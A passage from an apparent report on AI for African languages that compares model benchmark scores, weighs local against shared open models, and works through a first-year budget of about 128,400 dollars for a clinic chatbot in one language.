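| Lugha-Llama 8B | Small, adapted to African languages | 21.0 | 31.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Small, general | 39.6 | 70.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Medium, general | 52.6 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | Large, proprietary | 67.0 | 81.0 |

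Lugha-Llama came last even though its makers had trained it further on documents in African languages. Such training does not teach a model to follow instructions, and the model's low English score suggests that it struggled with the format of the tests as well as the languages. Well-adapted small models can do better, as Atlas-Chat did for Moroccan Arabic.

Small models cost less than large ones when each has a narrow job, and a clinic can run one on its own computer without an internet connection. Low cost matters because public debt leaves many governments little room for expensive national AI programmes, according to the Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (2026). But a separate model for every language and task would mean maintaining thousands of models, while a shared model spreads that work across languages and tasks.

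The best argument for local models is that they give a region control. Federated learning lets a region keep its data, but someone still has to combine the model updates, choose the model's design and decide when to release a new version. A researcher in the audience from CERN, the European physics laboratory, pointed out that organising this between countries would be harder than the technical work. A region could leave the project, but it could not easily remove its contribution from a model that others had already downloaded.

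A reasonable compromise is a shared open model that local teams adapt and test for particular uses. *Lugha-Llama* supports this, reporting better results in African languages from mixing African-language text with English educational documents. Local teams would still depend on whoever makes the shared model. Rethink Priorities suggests adapting leading models for languages with a moderate amount of data and collecting new data ethically for the rest, with tools that work offline.

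### A budget for one language

Suppose a Kenyan team wants a clinic chatbot to understand spoken questions in a language that has no public digital resources. The team needs 200 hours of usable speech, with transcripts for half of it.

The Bambara project described earlier kept about 69 per cent of its recordings after cutting silence and inaudible speech. At that rate, 200 usable hours require recording about 290. If 290 people each record an hour at the Kenyan speech project's rate of 16 dollars, they earn about 4,600 dollars. Wanzare and colleagues also list a fee of 700 shillings (about 5 dollars) to the coordinator for each person recruited in some languages, and daily allowances for rooms, meals and airtime. For two field workers over 30 days, these fees and allowances add about 6,200 dollars, not counting transport.

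Teams most easily underpay for transcription. Diarra, Coulibaly and Leventhal (2025), in *Cost Analysis of Human-corrected Transcription for Predominately Oral Languages*, followed ten Bambara transcribers for a month as they corrected machine transcripts of 53 hours of speech. In the field, one hour of speech took 36 hours of work. The Kenyan project paid transcribers 38 dollars an hour. If that rate was per hour of audio, and the work took as long as in Mali, they would have earned about 1.06 dollars per hour worked, less than Sama's employees took home. The project set its rates above Kenya's minimum wage, so its transcribers may have worked faster.

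This budget pays for time worked, at 4 dollars an hour, twice the highest take-home rate reported at Sama. The other assumptions are:

- Checking the transcripts takes 10 hours for each hour of speech.
- Speakers spend 1,000 hours writing sample answers and 1,000 hours ranking the chatbot's answers, with three people judging each pair so that disagreements stay visible.
- Speakers write 1,000 local test questions in 1,000 hours, and nurses check them for 1,000 dollars. Translated general and safety tests cost another 1,050 dollars.
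- Computing uses the earlier price of 3 dollars per chip-hour. Adapting the speech model takes 400 chip-hours, and adapting an open chat model takes eight chips for a week, three times over.
- Three employees earn 20,000 dollars each.
- A nine-member board meets monthly. Members receive 30 dollars and their expenses, and the board has a part-time secretary and its own technical adviser.

| Item | First-year cost in dollars |
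|---|---|
| Speakers' pay | 4,600 |
| Recruitment and field work | 6,200 |
| Transcription and checking | 18,400 |
| Writing and ranking answers | 8,000 |
| Testing | 6,100 |
| Computing power | 13,300 |
| Staff | 60,000 |
| Community board | 11,800 |
| Total | 128,400 |

The board takes about 9 per cent of the budget, so cost is a weak reason for leaving it out. Paying for transcription and checking by the hour of audio, at the Kenyan rates, would save about 11,900 dollars, almost exactly what the board costs. The budget does not cover running the chatbot. The board, the staff and further testing would need money every year. Projects in related languages could share engineers, which would cut the largest item.

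The February panel's moderator asked the speakers how they would spend 500 million dollars on widening access to AI. A first year of this work in 2,000 African languages would cost about 257 million dollars, or 128,400 dollars per language. Finding people would be harder than finding the money, since the plan needs 6,000 employees and, in every language, speakers who can read and write it well enough to transcribe. In a language with a few thousand speakers, people may not want to give as many as 290 recordings, and the board should be free to decide that the team will build nothing.
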